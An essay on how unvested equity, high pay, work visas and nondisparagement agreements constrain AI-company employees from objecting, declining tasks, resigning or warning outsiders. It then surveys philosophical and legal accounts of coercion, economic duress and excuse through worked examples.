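# Equity, pay, visas and exit agreements as constraints on AI workers' refusal

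## What can hold an AI worker in a job they object to?

Engineers and researchers at AI companies sometimes come to think that part of the work is wrong, for example because a manager cuts short the safety tests on a new model or the company sells to a customer whose purposes they distrust. Some refuse to go along. Four pressures often help explain why others carry on: they would lose shares in the company if they left, the pay is very high, their right to live in the country depends on the job, or a contract forbids them to criticise their employer.

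These pressures affect some ways of objecting more than others. A worker with a good reason not to resign may still have no reason to stay silent in a meeting.

### Four acts of refusal

Refusal can mean any of four acts. An employee can object internally, for example by telling a manager or signing a letter to the board, and go on doing the job. An employee can decline a task and leave it to somebody else while staying employed. An employee can resign, which ends their part in the work. Current and former employees can also warn outsiders by taking the concern to a regulator, a journalist or the public. People combine these acts in different ways. An engineer might resign without ever saying why, or complain to a regulator and stay in the job.

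Unvested equity can discourage resignation, because employees who resign give up shares that the company has promised but they have not yet earned. High pay can also discourage resignation, though a rival's salary may replace much of it. A nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company even with true statements or public information, can discourage workers from warning outsiders, but someone who has signed one can still decline a task, complain to a manager or quit. A work visa can discourage resignation, which ends the job for certain, and any act that risks dismissal.

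Equity also discourages acts that only risk dismissal, since a dismissed employee ordinarily loses unvested shares too, but it discourages them less than it discourages resigning. An employee with $4 million unvested might put the chance of dismissal for declining a task at 2%. The expected loss from declining is then 0.02 × $4 million, or $80,000. The loss from resigning is the whole $4 million, less whatever a new employer pays to make up for it. These numbers are invented, and the chance of dismissal could be far higher in a company that takes refusals badly. Still, when the losses differ fiftyfold, the $4 million is a much better explanation of why somebody did not quit than of why they never raised a concern. This arithmetic is less useful for a visa holder, because a 2% chance of having to leave the country has no obvious dollar value.

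### How equity in a private company works

Equity is part ownership of a company, and technology companies typically pay a significant part of their compensation in it. In an equity grant, the company promises the employee shares, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), or restricted stock units (which turn into shares once the employee has met certain conditions).

The employee then earns the grant gradually, on a vesting schedule. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), vesting governs the company's right to buy back shares transferred at the start, and sets the rate at which holders may exercise options. Orrick gives the market standard as four years of monthly vesting with a one-year "cliff", which means that nothing vests during the first year and the first 12 of the 48 monthly increments vest together at the end of it.

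An employee with a grant of 4,800 shares who leaves after eleven months keeps none of them. After twelve months she has 1,200, and she gains another 100 each month after that. The vested fraction after *m* months is zero while *m* is below 12, and *m*/48 from then until the end of the fourth year. She loses the rest if she leaves. If the grant consists of options, the unvested ones return to the company's pool for other employees. Carta's *Vesting*, a guide from a firm that sells equity-management software, describes this for people who leave before the cliff.

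In a fast-growing company, the cost of leaving can rise even as shares vest, because the grant is a fixed number of shares whose price can change. At month 12, our employee has 36/48 of the grant, or 75%, left to vest. At month 24 she has 50%. But if the share price has doubled in between, that 50% is worth as much as the whole grant was at month 12, so leaving costs her a third more than it did a year earlier. OpenAI's valuation doubled in the year to December 2024. An employer can also keep the unvested balance from ever reaching zero by making a new grant every year.

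Working for the required period may also not be enough. Carta describes a "double-trigger" unit, the most typical hybrid arrangement at later-stage private companies, which vests only once the employee has worked that long and an event such as a stock market listing has taken place. Whether someone who leaves between the two keeps the units depends on the terms of the grant.

An engineer can own valuable vested shares and still depend on a salary, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. They have no public market, and the company usually controls who may buy them. OpenAI (2025) warned that nobody can transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The ban covers pledges, so employees also need the company's agreement to use their shares as security for a loan. Anthropic (2026), nine months before its listing, gave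 notice that it would not recognise any sale its board had not approved. Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), often together with a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares ahead of an outsider.

Holders of private shares usually get the chance to sell some of them through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes one in which SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. Only people who had received their restricted stock units more than two years earlier could take part. That was roughly 400 current and former employees, at a time when the company had more than 2,000 staff. Each could sell up to $10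 million of vested stock.

The stock eligible for sale was worth $2 billion, however, so as much as $400 million of it might go unsold. In that case, current employees had priority and could sell their full $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million. Someone with $10 million of vested, eligible shares who had resigned the month before would not forfeit any, but might have to wait for a later round to sell $8 million of them. Goldman reported that OpenAI's earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. The company loosened the rules after criticism.

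A stock exchange listing lets employees sell their shares on the open market, but usually not immediately. Insiders, including employees, normally agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US government's investor guide *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*. Anthropic's Class A stock had never had a public market, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed. It began trading on 19 November 2026 with a staggered lock-up. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reported that up to 303 million shares unlock on 15 December, up to another 303 million on 5 January, and up to 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February.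 These batches include stock held by business partners as well as staff. Further releases follow the company's earnings reports over the next year until all the shares are unlocked.

Shareholders under a lock-up bear the risk that the price will fall before they can sell. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83; they opened at $111.50 and ended the second day at $88.30. But a lock-up gives people little reason to stay in the job, because it only delays the sale of shares they already own, whereas vesting rewards staying. The 315 million shares that insiders could sell on Anthropic's first day included those of former employees, who were under the same lock-up agreement as their old colleagues.

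About 5,300 Anthropic employees held a reported $232 billion between them, according to figures in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). On the day of the listing, the journalist Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* OpenAI had not yet listed, so its staff still depended on tender offers and the company's consent to sell their shares.

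All of this concerns shares that an employee has yet to earn or sell. In a clawback, the company takes back pay or equity that the employee has already earned. A threat to do this is much harder to pass off as an ordinary term of employment than a threat to cancel an unvested grant, which would deprive the employee of a future benefit.

### Four workers

To consider the pressures separately, suppose four people have worked on the same new model, and all believe the company is about to release it after skipping tests it had promised.

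Ruth is a US citizen who joined early. Her shares have vested, the company has gone public, and the lock-up is over, so she could sell everything today. If she resigns, she gives up her salary and any future grants but keeps what she has already earned.

Owen is also a citizen. He is fourteen months into a large four-year equity grant, just past the cliff, and 34 of its 48 monthly increments, or about 71%, have yet to vest. He can object in a meeting with little risk, but quitting would cost him more money than he has ever had.

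Ines holds an H-1B, the main US temporary visa for skilled workers. It is an employer-sponsored visa, which lets a foreigner live and work in a country while employed by a particular employer. If her job ends, she has a short grace period to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Her employer has also backed her application for permanent residence, which would end her need for a sponsor, but she is still waiting for it. Her equity is modest. She fears dismissal, so even declining a task looks dangerous to her in a way it does not to Owen.

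Paul has already resigned and taken whatever losses came with that. The company has now sent him an agreement in which he would promise never to criticise it. He no longer has tasks to decline or a manager to complain to, so his only remaining act of refusal is to warn outsiders, which the agreement would forbid. The pressure on him to sign depends largely on whether signing would bring him extra money or protect shares he already owns.

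### Justification, excuse and duress

Suppose Owen stays and helps release the model. He may defend himself with a justification, which is a reason why staying was not wrong in the circumstances. Perhaps he was the only person who could repair the tests, and his replacement would have dropped them. Or he may admit that staying was wrong and offer an excuse, which is a reason to blame him less, or not at all. The same fact can serve as either. If the grant would pay for a sick child's treatment, some people will think he was right to stay, and others will think he was wrong but should not be blamed harshly.

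If Owen was justified, he has nothing to apologise for, and a colleague in the same circumstances may do as he did. If he was only excused, the release was still a wrong he took part in, and Ruth, who worked beside him without his pressures, cannot use his excuse. Many people at AI companies would say they need neither defence, because nothing they did was wrong to begin with.

An excuse can also be full, removing the blame, or partial, reducing it. Kiener allows for both in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he writes that people coerced into damaging property are normally not blameworthy, or at least less so. Much of the argument about AI workers is about partial excuses, since few people would claim that a share grant removes all responsibility.

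Each pressure raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is duress, which can void an agreement or excuse an act, or only an inducement, a benefit that a person can turn down without being worse off. The answer depends largely on whether the employer is making a threat or an offer, and on the baseline used to judge whether the worker is better or worse off. The second question is whether the pressure excuses what a particular worker did or failed to do.

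A person can be coerced into doing something and still not be excused for it. Kiener gives the example of a threat to break someone's windows unless they kill another person. The threat is wrongful and, in one ordinary sense, coercive, but killing is far too serious for it to excuse. By the same reasoning, a threat that would excuse Ines for keeping quiet about a minor lapse might not excuse her for hiding a grave danger. The absence of coercion does not settle whether someone is excused either. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only a person or a group, not mere circumstances, can coerce someone. Even if Ines's employer never threatened her, her dependence on the visa made it harder for her to act, and that may well count when others decide how much to blame her.

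Paul faces a contract as well as a moral choice. Kiener distinguishes coercion that invalidates consent from coercion that reduces blame, and some theorists he surveys think the two differ in kind. A court could therefore find that Paul's promise binds him even though most people would forgive his silence. The court could also find the promise void, yet Paul might still deserve blame if he never felt threatened by it and kept quiet to stay on good terms with the company.

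## When is pressure duress, and when is it only inducement?

Hana is an accountant at a furniture company. Her contract promises a $20,000 bonus if she is still there at the end of December, and she stays. In the last week of the year, her manager tells her the company will pay only if she signs a new term requiring her to give six months' notice before leaving instead of one. She dislikes the term, but her rent is overdue and a lawsuit would take a year, so she signs.

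Most people would say that the company forced her, but nobody would say that about the original promise, even though it also made the money depend on something she did. The difference is hard to state because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* points out, threats and offers have the same form. In both, one person will do something if and only if the other person does something. The words "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

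### Nozick's conditions and his two baselines

Most recent philosophy on the subject starts from Robert Nozick's article *Coercion* (1969). Nozick looked for conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for one person, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some action A. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a teaching handout, reconstructs seven:

1. P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A.
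2. The threatened consequence makes A substantially less attractive to Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A less attractive.
4. Q refrains from A.
5. Q refrains at least partly because of the consequence, hoping to escape it or to make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
7. Q would be worse off doing A and suffering the consequence.

In Hana's case, A is refusing to sign. If she had wanted a longer notice period anyway, or had signed only to avoid upsetting a manager she was fond of, the fifth condition would fail, and the company would have threatened her without coercing her.

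The third condition separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells its staff that it will close the factory if they vote for a union. It is making a threat if it commits to closing in order to deter them. It is giving a warning if it would rather close than deal with a union and tells them so only to inform them. The case is disputed when the employer really would close but announces this to sway the vote.

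All this assumes that we can recognise a threat. A threat proposes to make somebody worse off than a baseline, which Nozick defined as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Following the Stanford entry, we can compare this baseline with the outcome that the recipient likes less. A robber's victim would rather lose her wallet than her life, and people who keep their wallets are not normally killed for it, so the robber is making a threat. Somebody who turns down a travel agent gets no holiday, which is normal for people who have not paid for one, so the agent is making an offer. Hana's worse outcome is losing the bonus, and employees who have met the terms of a bonus normally get it, so she faces a threat.

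"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat him at all. In Nozick's other case, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says the addict must now also beat somebody up to get it. This is a threat compared with what usually happens, but not compared with what morality requires, if we suppose that morality requires the supplier to sell him nothing.

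Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the world in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the world in which a dose costs $20, so both face threats. The rule also covers bad customs at work. If the furniture company made its staff sign something every December before it paid their bonuses, Hana would expect no money without signing. But she would still prefer that the company pay what it owes without that condition, so its proposal would still be a threat.

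Preference cannot always set the baseline. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought it should, even where custom and morality agree. The Stanford entry objects that most workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who threatens to fire people for shirking seems to be coercing them.

### Frankfurt's objection

Harry Frankfurt rejected the expected course of events as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a poorer offer. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, Frankfurt would instead compare the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A robber's victim would have kept both her money and her life if he had never intervened. The merchant's customer would have no goods at all without him, so the higher price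 does not make her worse off.

This baseline alone would excuse too much, since anyone who refuses to sell a dying man his medicine leaves him no worse off than if they had never met. Frankfurt therefore added that refusing a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient "in his power". The recipient must need the benefit to prevent a serious decline in welfare and be unable to get it readily from anyone else, and the proposer must be demanding an unfair or improper price.

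To decide whether Hana faces a threat, we have to compare her situation with one where something is removed, and it is not obvious what to remove. If we remove only her manager's demand, she has $20,000. If we remove the company altogether, she has no bonus to lose, and we have to ask whether she is in its power. She probably is, because nobody else owes her this money, she needs it for the rent, and the company is attaching a condition to something it already owes her. A colleague with ample savings would face a threat only if we removed the demand alone.

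Even so, Frankfurt would probably deny that the company coerced Hana. He thought that people who submit to a threat because submitting is the most reasonable course are still making a choice, and are still responsible for it. In his view, a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim cannot control and would prefer not to act on. The handout's example is a man so terrified of bees that he will do anything to avoid a sting, even when he knows that the sting would be the lesser evil. Hana, by contrast, weighed a long notice period against her rent. By Frankfurt's test, most people who hand over a wallet at gunpoint have not been coerced either, and according to the Stanford entry, few other philosophers have thought that a threat must overwhelm the victim's will in this way to count as coercion.

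### Wertheimer's two-part test

Later work usually starts from Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which sets two conditions for a proposal to be coercive. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer says he will make the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial. Whether it is met also depends on the demand, since someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

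Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, adapts two of Wertheimer's examples to show why rights seem to matter. A private pharmacist sells someone urgently needed medicine for a fair and affordable $50. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to provide the same medicine free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Both customers need the medicine and must pay $50 to get it. But only the second customer could reasonably ask for the money back on the ground of coercion, because only that customer already had a right to the medicine. The furniture company resembles the corrupt pharmacist because it made Hana give something more for a bonus she had already earned.

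She would have a weaker case if her manager had only mentioned the bonus over lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* says that breaking a contract could presumably be the content of a threat, but leaves open whether breaking a promise could. Anyone who uses Wertheimer's test must therefore decide what people owe each other before deciding whether one of them has coerced another.

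Wertheimer thought that different purposes call for different baselines. Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning swimmer only if paid $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a third handout, lists the tests he thought we might apply. Under a statistical test, the proposal is an offer, since the swimmer would otherwise drown. Under a moral test, it is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to attempt the rescue for nothing. A phenomenological test depends on how the proposal feels to the swimmer. Wertheimer relied on the moral test to decide whether somebody acted wrongly or whether an agreement binds.

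### Can an offer coerce?

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objected to defining coercion in terms of rights. Socialists and free-market liberals have argued for generations about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve, and both sides believed they were arguing about freedom. If coercion meant a violation of rights, they would first have to decide whether capitalism is just, and after that it would no longer matter whether to call it coercive.

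Zimmerman's own definition compares utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the person. P coerces Q only if

u(Q complies and avoids the threatened consequence) − u(Q refuses and suffers it) ≥ *n*,

where *n* is a threshold. Say that Hana would pay $5,000 to avoid the longer notice period. Signing leaves her $15,000 better off than refusing and losing the bonus, which is surely enough. Zimmerman does not put a figure on *n*. He admits that he has no clear intuition about a man who must hand over $199 or see somebody throw ink on his $200 blazer.

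Zimmerman was mainly interested in proposals that people are glad to receive. Suppose there are two factories on an island, both with much worse jobs than those on the mainland. The owner of one kidnaps a worker, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a job that will save him from starving. Now suppose instead that the owner of the other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, gets to the beach first and makes the same offer. The worker would welcome either offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper took away his chance of a job on the mainland.

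Zimmerman holds that an offer coerces when the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting position and the proposer is actively preventing them from having it. A trader who corners the market in penicillin and sells it to the sick at an outrageous price is coercing them, while one who charges the same price because he happens to own the last supply after an accident is only exploiting them. Zimmerman leaves open whether ordinary wages are coercive. On his account, that is largely a factual question about whether workers could have had something much better and whether employers stopped them, for instance by breaking unions.

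One of Zimmerman's examples, taken from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, is close to Hana's. A man has owed money for so long that his creditor no longer expects to be repaid. The debtor says he will repay it if the creditor does a disagreeable job for him. Since the creditor expects nothing, this counts as an offer, but Zimmerman still calls it coercive because the debtor is the one keeping the money from him. So the furniture company could not have improved its position by stalling until Hana gave up on her bonus.

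Lyons explained such cases differently. He said P's offer to Q is coercive if P knows that Q is rationally reluctant to make the trade, and one of two other conditions is met. Either Q knows she has a right to the benefit on easier terms, or she knows P would have given it to her on easier terms if the chance to trade had not come up. The second condition does not require a right, as in Lyons's example of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and the cause may be just, but the threat is coercive because the money would otherwise have kept coming.

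Leaving rights out of the theory creates a problem, which an editor of Zimmerman's article raised with him. A thief who takes a car that its driver needs for work, then offers to return it in exchange for a chore, is plainly coercing the driver. But the driver might have stolen the car himself, and its rightful owner might find it years later, take it back and make the same offer. The owner too would have removed the driver from a position the driver strongly preferred. Zimmerman was unsure what to say about this second case, and suggested that we might have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory. That is a lot to give up, because an employer who recovers a bonus it had paid to the wrong person, and then offers that person the same sum for signing a new contract, does not seem to be coercing anybody.

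Other philosophers think an offer can coerce even when the proposer did not cause the recipient's bad options. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. He did not make the child ill or the mother poor. Feinberg still called the offer coercive because it leaves her to choose between two evils, although he accepted that it also gives her an option she lacked before. He focused on the pressure on the person choosing. Joan McGregor looked instead at bargaining power. On her account, the stronger party coerces the weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, and if it can influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil and takes advantage of this.

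Zimmerman replies that taking advantage of someone's misfortune may be as bad as causing it, and that a promise a rescuer extracts from a drowning man may be morally void whether or not the rescuer pushed him in, but that a rescuer who was only passing did not make him unfree. According to the Stanford entry, Feinberg's test also has some odd results. A very tempting offer could coerce someone merely by being tempting, and so could a threat to pat a person on the back, if that person dreaded it enough.

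Wertheimer had another reason for resisting the idea that desperate circumstances coerce. People with cancer want to be able to authorise chemotherapy, and somebody who is unemployed and close to starving wants to be able to accept an unattractive job. If desperation cancelled consent, people would lose the ability to make binding agreements when they most needed it. This is a good argument against treating every bad option as coercion, but it gives little reason to enforce the millionaire's bargain, which we might refuse to enforce simply because it is vile.

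Garnett thinks the two sides mean different things by "coercion". It can be a wrong that one person does to another, which affects blame and contracts, and in this sense it depends on rights. It can also be something bad in a person's life: subjection to another person's will. Someone in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 may suffer coercion in the second sense, even if the buyer violates none of the seller's rights.

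### Anderson on the coercer's power

Nozick's conditions mostly concern what the victim believes and does. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, points out that a man with a gun and a child with a toy water pistol could both meet the conditions that apply to the coercer. Both can make a threat, mean it and expect it to work, but only the man is able to coerce anyone.

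*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) defines coercion as using a large difference in power to constrain what somebody else can do, either directly or by threat. The clearest examples are killing, injuring and imprisoning, which stop a person from doing almost anything. Anderson extends the idea to depriving people of food, shelter or tools, and perhaps to shutting them out of the banking system. Because this account focuses on the coercer's power more than the victim's response, a criminal law can be coercive even if everybody who obeys it would have behaved the same way without it.

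Anderson also asks how the weaker party became weak. Digging a hole and pushing someone in is very different from finding someone who fell in through their own foolishness, even though the only possible rescuer has great control over them in both cases.

By this standard, it is doubtful that the furniture company is coercing Hana. It can keep $20,000 from her, but it cannot stop her from working for somebody else, renting another flat or seeing a lawyer. If losing the money would make her homeless, the company's power over her would look more like the kind Anderson has in mind. He would also want to know whether she was short of rent because she had spent the bonus before it arrived. His approach suits his main purpose, explaining what is distinctive about the power of states, police and armed robbers, but it is less helpful for distinguishing one pay dispute from another.

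### Economic duress in contract law

A court only has to decide whether Hana's new term binds her, and can leave open whether she was free in some deeper sense. Duress makes a contract voidable, meaning the victim may choose to cancel it. (Duress can also be a defence to a crime, under much stricter conditions.) For much of its history, the common law recognised only threats of physical harm or imprisonment as duress. Courts later extended the doctrine to financial pressure, such as withholding goods or payments.

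*Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) sets out the test that US courts now use. Someone who wants to escape a contract must show that the other party made a threat or did some other act that was improper or wrongful and left them no reasonable alternative but to submit. Hard bargaining does not meet this test.

Pressure counts as duress only if the other party's conduct produced it and it influenced the decision to sign. In a case against the Metropolitan Museum of Art, a court upheld the sale of a painting whose owners had sold it to secure their own safety, because the defendant had not caused the duress. The company did not cause Hana's trouble with her landlord either, but it chose to hold back money that would have ended it. Kiener and Patterson concede that circumstances and conduct are often hard to separate in this way.

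Judges have sometimes written that duress deprives people of their free will, but Kiener and Patterson think this cannot be literally true, because even someone at gunpoint weighs the options and decides. Hana therefore does not have to show that she panicked, but she does have to show that she had no reasonable alternative. Her best evidence is that she could not wait a year for a judgment with her rent overdue.

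It is unclear how far back a court should look for alternatives. Hana, for example, might have been able to save more in the spring. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, finds the same problem in the criminal defence, where judges ask whether the defendant had a chance to avoid the danger but do not say over what period. He concludes that lawyers have no reasonably determinate idea of coercion and should stop using the concept. That goes too far for contracts, where judges can at least use the terms of the earlier bargain to establish what each side already owed.

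### Threats to do something lawful

"Improper" is the hardest word to apply, because people often threaten things they have every right to do. Kiener and Patterson borrow a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In both, a customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub, and the owner lets him in to avoid losing $1,000. The customer has threatened to take his business elsewhere in the first case and to spread false rumours in the second. The owner's consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, even though he feels the same pressure in both, so the pressure alone cannot explain the difference.

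One explanation, which Mitchell Berman has defended, is that it is wrong to threaten to do anything that it would be wrong to do. Spreading lies is wrong, for example, but going to a different club is not. Blackmail is a problem for this explanation, because a person may be free to reveal somebody's secret and still do wrong by demanding money to keep it. Kiener notes that some theorists cover such cases by adding that a threat is also illegitimate if the threatened act is permissible but has no proper connection with the demand. His example is a threat to report a person's crimes to the police unless they enrol in a clinical trial. Philosophers who build legitimacy into the definition of coercion also compare two threats of dismissal. A boss who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is within his rights, but one who demands sex under the same threat is not.

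Grant Lamond located the wrong of coercion in the coercer's intention to do something because the other person will dislike it. But people do that in small ways without needing special justification. A host might seat a rival between two dull guests at dinner, for example. White, in *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), asks what separates permissible threats from objectionable ones. According to the Stanford entry's summary, he answers that the threatener makes the victim responsible for whether the threat is carried out, and that the victim often should not have to bear that responsibility.

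Kiener and Patterson focus on the threatener's standing rather than the victim's state of mind. They propose that duress occurs when the party applying the pressure has disqualified itself from claiming rights under the contract by breaking the norms for obtaining consent. They take the idea from the early modern jurist Samuel Pufendorf and develop it using the contemporary philosopher Stephen Darwall's work on the demands people address to one another. Suppose Hana gives one month's notice in March and the company insists on six. She could answer that the company has no standing to insist, because it got her signature by withholding money it owed her. The club owner could not say this to the customer who threatened to take his business elsewhere, because that customer did nothing to lose his standing.

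This explains well why the wrongdoer, in particular, should not profit from the agreement, but it helps little with the hard cases, because someone still has to decide which ways of obtaining consent are improper.

### Three versions of the bonus

The differences between the accounts are clearer if we change the facts. In the first version, the company owes Hana the bonus, and she needs the money too badly to wait for a court. In the second, the company still owes it, but she has savings and could get a judgment within weeks. In the third, she needs the money as badly as in the first, but her contract doesn't mention a bonus. The company has paid one every December, and would have done so again if it hadn't thought of asking for longer notice. None of these writers discusses Hana, so the verdicts below come from applying their tests to her case.

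| Account | Owed, and she cannot wait | Owed, but she can wait | Customary, never owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Coercion | Coercion only if refusing is still much less attractive | Coercion |
| Frankfurt | A threat, but probably not coercion | At most a threat | A threat if the price is unfair, but probably not coercion |
| Wertheimer | Coercion | Not coercion | Not coercion |
| Lyons | Coercion | Coercion | Coercion |
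| Zimmerman | Coercion | Depends on the threshold | Coercion |
| Feinberg | Coercion if the pressure is great enough | Probably not coercion | Same as the first version |
| Anderson | Doubtful | Not coercion | Doubtful |
| Economic duress | Probably voidable | Binding | Probably binding |
| Kiener and Patterson | Voidable | Perhaps voidable | Probably binding |

In the second version, the company behaves just as badly as in the first, but Hana has an easy way out. Under both Wertheimer's test and the legal one, she is expected to go to court for her bonus rather than sign and cancel later. A practical reason for this is that nobody could rely on a settlement if people could cancel whenever it suited them. Kiener and Patterson put less weight on a lack of alternatives. On their view, a company that used an unpaid debt to get her signature may have lost its standing to hold her to the agreement,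 however much money she had. But they also think that the victim's response matters, so it is not certain that they would let her cancel.

Those who start from rights and those who start from what would otherwise have happened disagree about the third version. Lyons would call the company's proposal a threat because the company would have paid Hana anyway. For Wertheimer, the company is free to stop paying a bonus it doesn't owe, so it may ask for something in return for continuing. Wertheimer gives the better answer on whether the new term should bind her, because otherwise an employer that had paid bonuses for ten years would have less freedom to bargain than one that had never paid any. But Hana had arranged her life around the money, and the company threatened to stop it only to get her signature. She has good reason to feel that she signed under a threat, even if she cannot get out of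 the contract.

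## When does pressure excuse what a worker does?

Hana's manager got her to agree to a notice period by holding back a bonus she had earned, and she can probably escape that agreement. Suppose that in the same week a batch of 500 sofas fails its fire test. He tells Hana, who keeps the stock ledger, to enter it under the number of a batch that passed, so that the warehouse will ship it. If she refuses, he will hold back the $20,000 bonus, and her rent is still overdue. The threat is just as bad as before, but hardly anyone would think it excuses her for sending flammable furniture into strangers' homes.

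Wertheimer's view leads us to expect results like this. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, he held that claims of coercion can have different truth conditions because people make them for different purposes. Coercion seems both to invalidate a confession and to relieve people of responsibility for what they do, but facts that are enough to throw out a confession may not be enough to relieve someone of responsibility. For example, a court might refuse to hear a suspect's confession because police had questioned him for ten hours. But if he spent the tenth hour accusing a neighbour he knew to be innocent, the neighbour could fairly blame him as well as the police.

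This is partly because different people lose out. When a court cancels Hana's new notice term, the company loses only something it had no right to get. The people who buy the sofas took no part in the threat, yet excusing Hana would mean that they have less of a complaint against her, or none, because somebody else treated her badly. Hana is also entitled to give up her own freedom to leave at short notice, but not other people's safety.

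### Duress as a criminal defence

Criminal courts have long had to decide how much pressure excuses harm to others. An influential American test is section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, drew up for states to adopt. A defendant has the defence if three things are true:

1. Somebody used unlawful force, or threatened to use it, against the defendant or another person.
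2. The defendant committed the offence because of this.
3. A "person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist.

The section then denies the defence to anyone who recklessly got into a situation where duress was probable. Someone who got into it negligently loses the defence only where the offence requires no more than negligence.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Toscano* (1977) concerned a chiropractor who wrote a false medical report for a group of insurance fraudsters. By his account, their leader telephoned three times, and on the last call warned that he and his wife would "jump at shadows" when they left his office by its dark entrance. Toscano received nothing for the report, and afterwards he moved house and tried to get a gun permit. The prosecution suggested that he wrote the report because of gambling debts. The trial judge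 would not let the jury consider duress, reasoning that the danger was not immediate and Toscano could have gone to the police. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $500.

The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial and adopted the code's test for every crime except murder. Defendants would no longer have to show that the danger was immediate, but judges should still mention immediacy to the jury, along with the gravity of the threatened harm, the seriousness of the crime, who was in danger, and the defendant's chances to escape, resist or get official help. Because the new test was open-ended, the court made defendants prove duress on the balance of probabilities. One judge dissented on that point.

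The code's drafters wanted a standard between cowardice and heroism. They thought it hypocritical to hold a defendant to a standard that his judges would not say they could and should meet themselves. Jurors may consider his size, strength, age and health, but not his temperament, so the law expects as much of a timid person as of anyone else.

Hawaii has a similar test, but Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* justifies it differently, on the ground that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. The two reasons can lead to different verdicts. If nine in ten accountants would relabel the sofas, Hawaii's reasoning begins to favour Hana, but the drafters would still ask whether any of the nine had shown the firmness we can reasonably expect of people.

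### Why the defence excludes economic loss

Nobody has threatened Hana with force, so under section 2.09 a jury would never get as far as considering her firmness. The New Jersey judges cited earlier cases in which courts had refused to treat job loss or the prospect of "financial ruin" as duress. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) explains that the code follows the older law in recognising only threats to the body. The official commentary simply asserts that threats to property or reputation "cannot exercise sufficient power" over people of reasonable firmness.

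The code covers threats of non-deadly violence, so a jury could consider a threatened beating but not a threat to destroy somebody's livelihood. It is hard to believe that people in general find the beating harder to resist, since many would rather be beaten than lose their livelihood. Wright asks why a threat to someone's home or livelihood should not count, especially when the crime is as minor as driving a car with some marijuana in it. He also notes that in federal sentencing, a threat of substantial damage to property can reduce a defendant's sentence but financial hardship cannot, however severe, and he finds no obvious explanation for the difference.

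The limit has a practical basis. Financial pressure is so common that almost anyone who falsified records for an employer could claim they feared losing their job. Punishment is also more likely to deter people who fear for their money than people who fear for their lives. *Understanding Criminal Law* quotes Hobbes's argument that no law can oblige a man to give up his own preservation, since he will die at once if he obeys it and only later if he breaks it. Someone who stands to lose $20,000, however, may well fear prison more than the loss. A court can also order an employer to repay lost wages, but it cannot undo a killing.

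Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, point out that criminal verdicts are generally either guilty or not guilty, although excuses come in degrees. A court that accepted financial pressure as duress would have to acquit the defendant altogether. When we judge a colleague, we can treat the same pressure as a partial excuse.

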